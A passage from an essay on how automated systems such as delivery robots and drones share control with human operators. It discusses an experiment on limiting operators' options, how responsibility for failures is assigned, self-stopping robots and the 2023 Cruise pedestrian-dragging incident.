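Software can also rule out the most dangerous ways of taking over. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who each supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. In each flight, a sound signalled a problem such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. The person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out any others. In the first nine flights, it always left the right action available.

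People with one available action chose correctly more often than the other groups, which is unsurprising because they could go wrong only by rejecting the action or running out of time. People with two actions did not do detectably better than people with six. This is more surprising, because a blind guess between two actions should have been right much more often.

On the tenth flight, the drone crashed whatever anyone did. People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Having a second option was therefore enough to make people feel more responsible for a crash they couldn't prevent. But part of the difference may come from the earlier flights, in which people with several options had made more mistakes.

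It's unclear whether designers should want operators to feel less responsible. An operator who holds back for fear of causing an injury might act sooner if she had one approved action, but an operator who is there to catch the software's mistakes might take that action without thinking. The experiment can't settle this, because the system handed over control on every flight, so participants never had to decide whether to intervene. They also faced no real consequences. They rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions, and they had no good reason to do so before the last flight.

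Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against leaving useless options on the screen to make it look as though the operator has a choice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about oversight in general in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They argue that it can create an illusion of control if people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it.

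In the robot example, the software could disable "reverse" when the rear camera detects a pedestrian. This would make a takeover safer and reduce the operator's expected penalty without any change in the law. But if the camera missed the pedestrian, the operator might assume the way was clear because the button was available.

### Letting the machine stop itself

The most thorough remedy is a system that handles its own failures, as level 4 vehicles must. A delivery robot could wait at the kerb unless it was very likely to get across, and return there if a sensor failed. The operator would not have to notice the van, judge the danger or weigh the penalties in a few seconds. Bainbridge recommended automatic responses for failures that develop this quickly, since no change to the penalties can give a person more time.

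Stopping is not always safe, though. A robot that stops halfway across the road may be in front of the van. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless taxis. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to be safer, but the software had not recognised that she was underneath.

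No operator chose that manoeuvre, so the company faced the questions afterwards, and California suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars later that month. Removing the human backup makes it harder to blame someone who had little control. The people who decided when and how the vehicle should stop, and how much testing was enough, must answer for the harm, and they had months to make those decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe a role for human oversight at this level too, in which people study a system's performance over days or weeks and redesign it to prevent future harm.

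Many companies will still want a remote operator to restart robots that have stopped. A stopped robot stays at the kerb if she does nothing, so fear of blame would make her slow to send it into the road, rather than slow to take it out as before. That is usually safer for pedestrians, but a robot she is afraid to restart could block a wheelchair user or an ambulance.
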